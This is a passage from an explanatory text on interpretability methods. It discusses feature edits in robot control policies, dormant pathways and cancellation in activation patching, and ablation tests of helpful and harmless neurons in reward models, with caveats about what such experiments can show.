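| Edit | Velocity error (m/s) | Episodes without collision | Camera exposure | Episodes without collision |
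|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.322 | 99.0% | 3,597 | 99.1% |
| Fixed shift along one feature | 0.305 | 99.0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Learned gains | 0.318 | 98.8% | 3,453 | 97.0% |
| Learned offsets | 0.129 | 80.6% | 1,261 | 45.8% |
| Learned gains and offsets | 0.085 | 98.7% | 1,151 | 96.5% |

On a third task, flying in formation, passing the activity through the SAE without editing it barely changed the error (0.284, compared with 0.280 for the original policy), so the improvements came from the edits.

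These edits are better evidence of how to control the policy than of what its features normally do. Gains can only strengthen or weaken signals the policy already produces, and they had little effect on their own. Offsets add activity even when a feature is inactive. The original policy had never encountered cameras, and the researchers acknowledge that its activity doesn't directly represent avoiding them. The second policy received information about the cameras and used the existing features to steer around them.

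The researchers also tried editing all 30 values directly. In the formation task, 12.7% of robots reached their goals safely with this method, compared with 99.4% when the researchers edited the selected features. The difference could mean that the features are useful units, or that a second policy is harder to train when it has to choose 60 numbers at each step. Editing randomly selected SAE features would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

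### Pathways that the intact network doesn't use

When changing activity along a direction consistently changes a behaviour, researchers usually take this as evidence that the corresponding representation influences the behaviour, as the interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) states. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this inference can fail.

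Their simplest example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden neurons:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3 = x$$

The first neuron varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second has a connection to the output but is always silent. Only the third passes the signal on. Now take the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the first two. Replacing the activity along $v$ with its value on another input, $x'$, gives

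$$h' = \left(\frac{x + x'}{2},\; \frac{x' - x}{2},\; x\right), \qquad y' = x'$$

The output changes as if the network had received $x'$, although the third neuron hasn't changed. The edit uses variation in the first neuron to activate the second, which Makelov and colleagues call a dormant pathway.

Removing the direction $v$ is just as misleading. Setting the first two neurons to zero leaves the output at $x$, but removing $v$ changes the activity to $(x/2, -x/2, x)$, which makes the output 0 for every input. An experimenter would wrongly conclude that $v$ carries the whole signal.

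Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, on a name-completion task. Replacing activity along one learned direction in a feed-forward layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but replacing the entire layer's activity slightly increased that preference. When they deleted the part of the direction that had no connection to the output, its effect fell to 13.5%. After the same deletion, the effect of a direction in the shared stream between layers fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

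The term "dormant" makes sense only if individual neurons are the natural units. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that, in the three-neuron network, a different choice of axes would make $v$ the direction that carries the signal. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) note in *Whose Effect Is It?* that other researchers dispute the dormant-pathway interpretation of the original case, and they offer a more general explanation based on cancellation. For small changes, the effect of replacing all of a layer's activity is the sum of the effects of replacing it along each of its perpendicular directions. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole layer only if the remaining directions together push the output the opposite way.

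In the three-neuron network, replacing activity along $v$ changes the output by $x' - x$, and replacing it along $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ changes it by $-(x' - x)$. These two effects cancel in the intact network, much as A and B cancelled in the average over turns, and the third neuron adds another $x' - x$. An algorithm that searches for the direction with the largest effect will tend to select one direction from such a pair. On one benchmark, learned directions had a median effect two to three times that of replacing the whole state. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the network's own effect instead of to have the largest effect.

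It is therefore useful to compare an edit with replacing everything at the same location, but the result depends on the location chosen. In the three-neuron network, replacing the whole hidden layer gives the same output as editing $v$, so this comparison reveals no problem. The problem shows up when only the first two neurons are replaced, because that has no effect.

Edits can also produce the right behaviour in an unusual way without a perfect cancellation. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) found that adding a steering vector in one language model produced the intended next step in 64.3% of new examples. But only 5.7% to 13.4% of the vector's squared length was in the 16 dimensions that the researchers had identified as the model's own representation of that step. The quadrotor offsets may have worked similarly.

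### Helpful, harmless and shared neurons

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) sorted neurons by whether they served one objective or two, rather than searching for directions. A reward model scores a language model's responses, and training uses the score as the reward. It is not a policy, because it judges outputs rather than choosing them, but it has the same problem of several functions sharing neurons.

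Researchers trained 54 reward models to prefer helpful responses, harmless responses, or both. They selected the neurons with the highest average activity in the helpful models and in the harmless models. The neurons shared by these two sets made up about half of the combined set, compared with 30% for random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer. The researchers then zeroed each part of the combined set in the models trained on both objectives. The table shows the resulting change in accuracy in percentage points.

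| Neurons removed | Helpfulness tasks | Harmlessness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | −0.83 | 0.00 |
| Harmless-only | −0.76 | −1.18 |
| Shared | −4.40 | −10.00 |

Removing the shared neurons had the largest effect, but the comparison isn't quite fair. If the helpful and harmless sets were equally large, an overlap of one half makes the shared set twice as large as the helpful-only or harmless-only set. The selection also favoured neurons with high average activity, so setting them to zero removes large constant contributions. Tanwar and Atanasova tried mean ablation too, but chose zeros because results with means varied much more between models. Random sets matched for size and average activity would be a better comparison.

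To test whether the shared neurons did the same job for both objectives, the researchers copied these neurons' activity into the combined models, first from the helpful models and then from the harmless ones. They scored each pair of changes in accuracy as +1 if both went in the same direction and −1 if they went in opposite directions. On harmlessness tasks, the average was −0.500, compared with +0.375 for random neurons, so the two sources usually had opposite effects. On helpfulness tasks, it was only −0.039, compared with +0.088 for random neurons. The shared neurons seem to carry conflicting information about when to refuse a request, but the helpfulness tasks show little sign of a conflict.

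### Double dissociation

If removing a group ruins left turns and spares right turns, left turns might just be harder. Finding a second group whose removal ruins right turns and spares left turns, a result called a double dissociation, rules this out. If both kinds of turn depended on a single resource, such as the number of working neurons, the removal that reduced this resource more would harm both turns at least as much as the other removal, so the opposite patterns could not occur.

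Tanwar and Atanasova's tests on the single-objective models seem to show such a pattern. The table gives each model's accuracy on tasks that compare two responses, before and after they removed that model's own neurons.

| Task | Harmless model | Helpful model |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse dangerous requests | 95.8% → 71.9% | 0.2% → 14.1% |
| Refuse offensive requests | 99.0% → 71.6% | 18.7% → 35.1% |
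| Answer safe requests that sound unsafe | 5.8% → 32.8% | 91.4% → 70.1% |

They conclude that each set of neurons supports its own objective and inhibits the other. But every accuracy figure also moved towards 50%, the level expected from random guessing. The models had been doing much worse than chance on the tasks that improved, so damage that only made the scores less reliable would have the same effect. The two sets were also removed from different models, whereas a double dissociation compares two removals from the same network.

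In the combined models, removing the harmless-only neurons lowered performance on harmlessness tasks by 1.18 points, compared with 0 points for removing the helpful-only neurons. Removing the helpful-only neurons lowered performance more on helpfulness tasks, but the difference was only 0.07 points, which is too small to establish a double dissociation.

Even a clear double dissociation doesn't prove that two groups have separate functions. Suppose group D always adds 0.5 to the steering and group E always subtracts 0.5, while a third group adds 0.4 on left turns and subtracts 0.4 on right turns. Zero-ablating D changes the outputs to −0.1 on left turns and −0.9 on right turns, so the policy always steers right. Zero-ablating E makes it always steer left. If we score only the direction of steering, removing D causes errors only on left turns and removing E only on right turns, even though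 neither group responds to the turn.

Mean ablation would expose this mistake, because holding D or E at its average changes nothing. But it could still miss some of what a group does. A group containing both A and C from the first example could show a double dissociation with B on images without obstacles, and that test wouldn't reveal that the group also helps the policy avoid obstacles.
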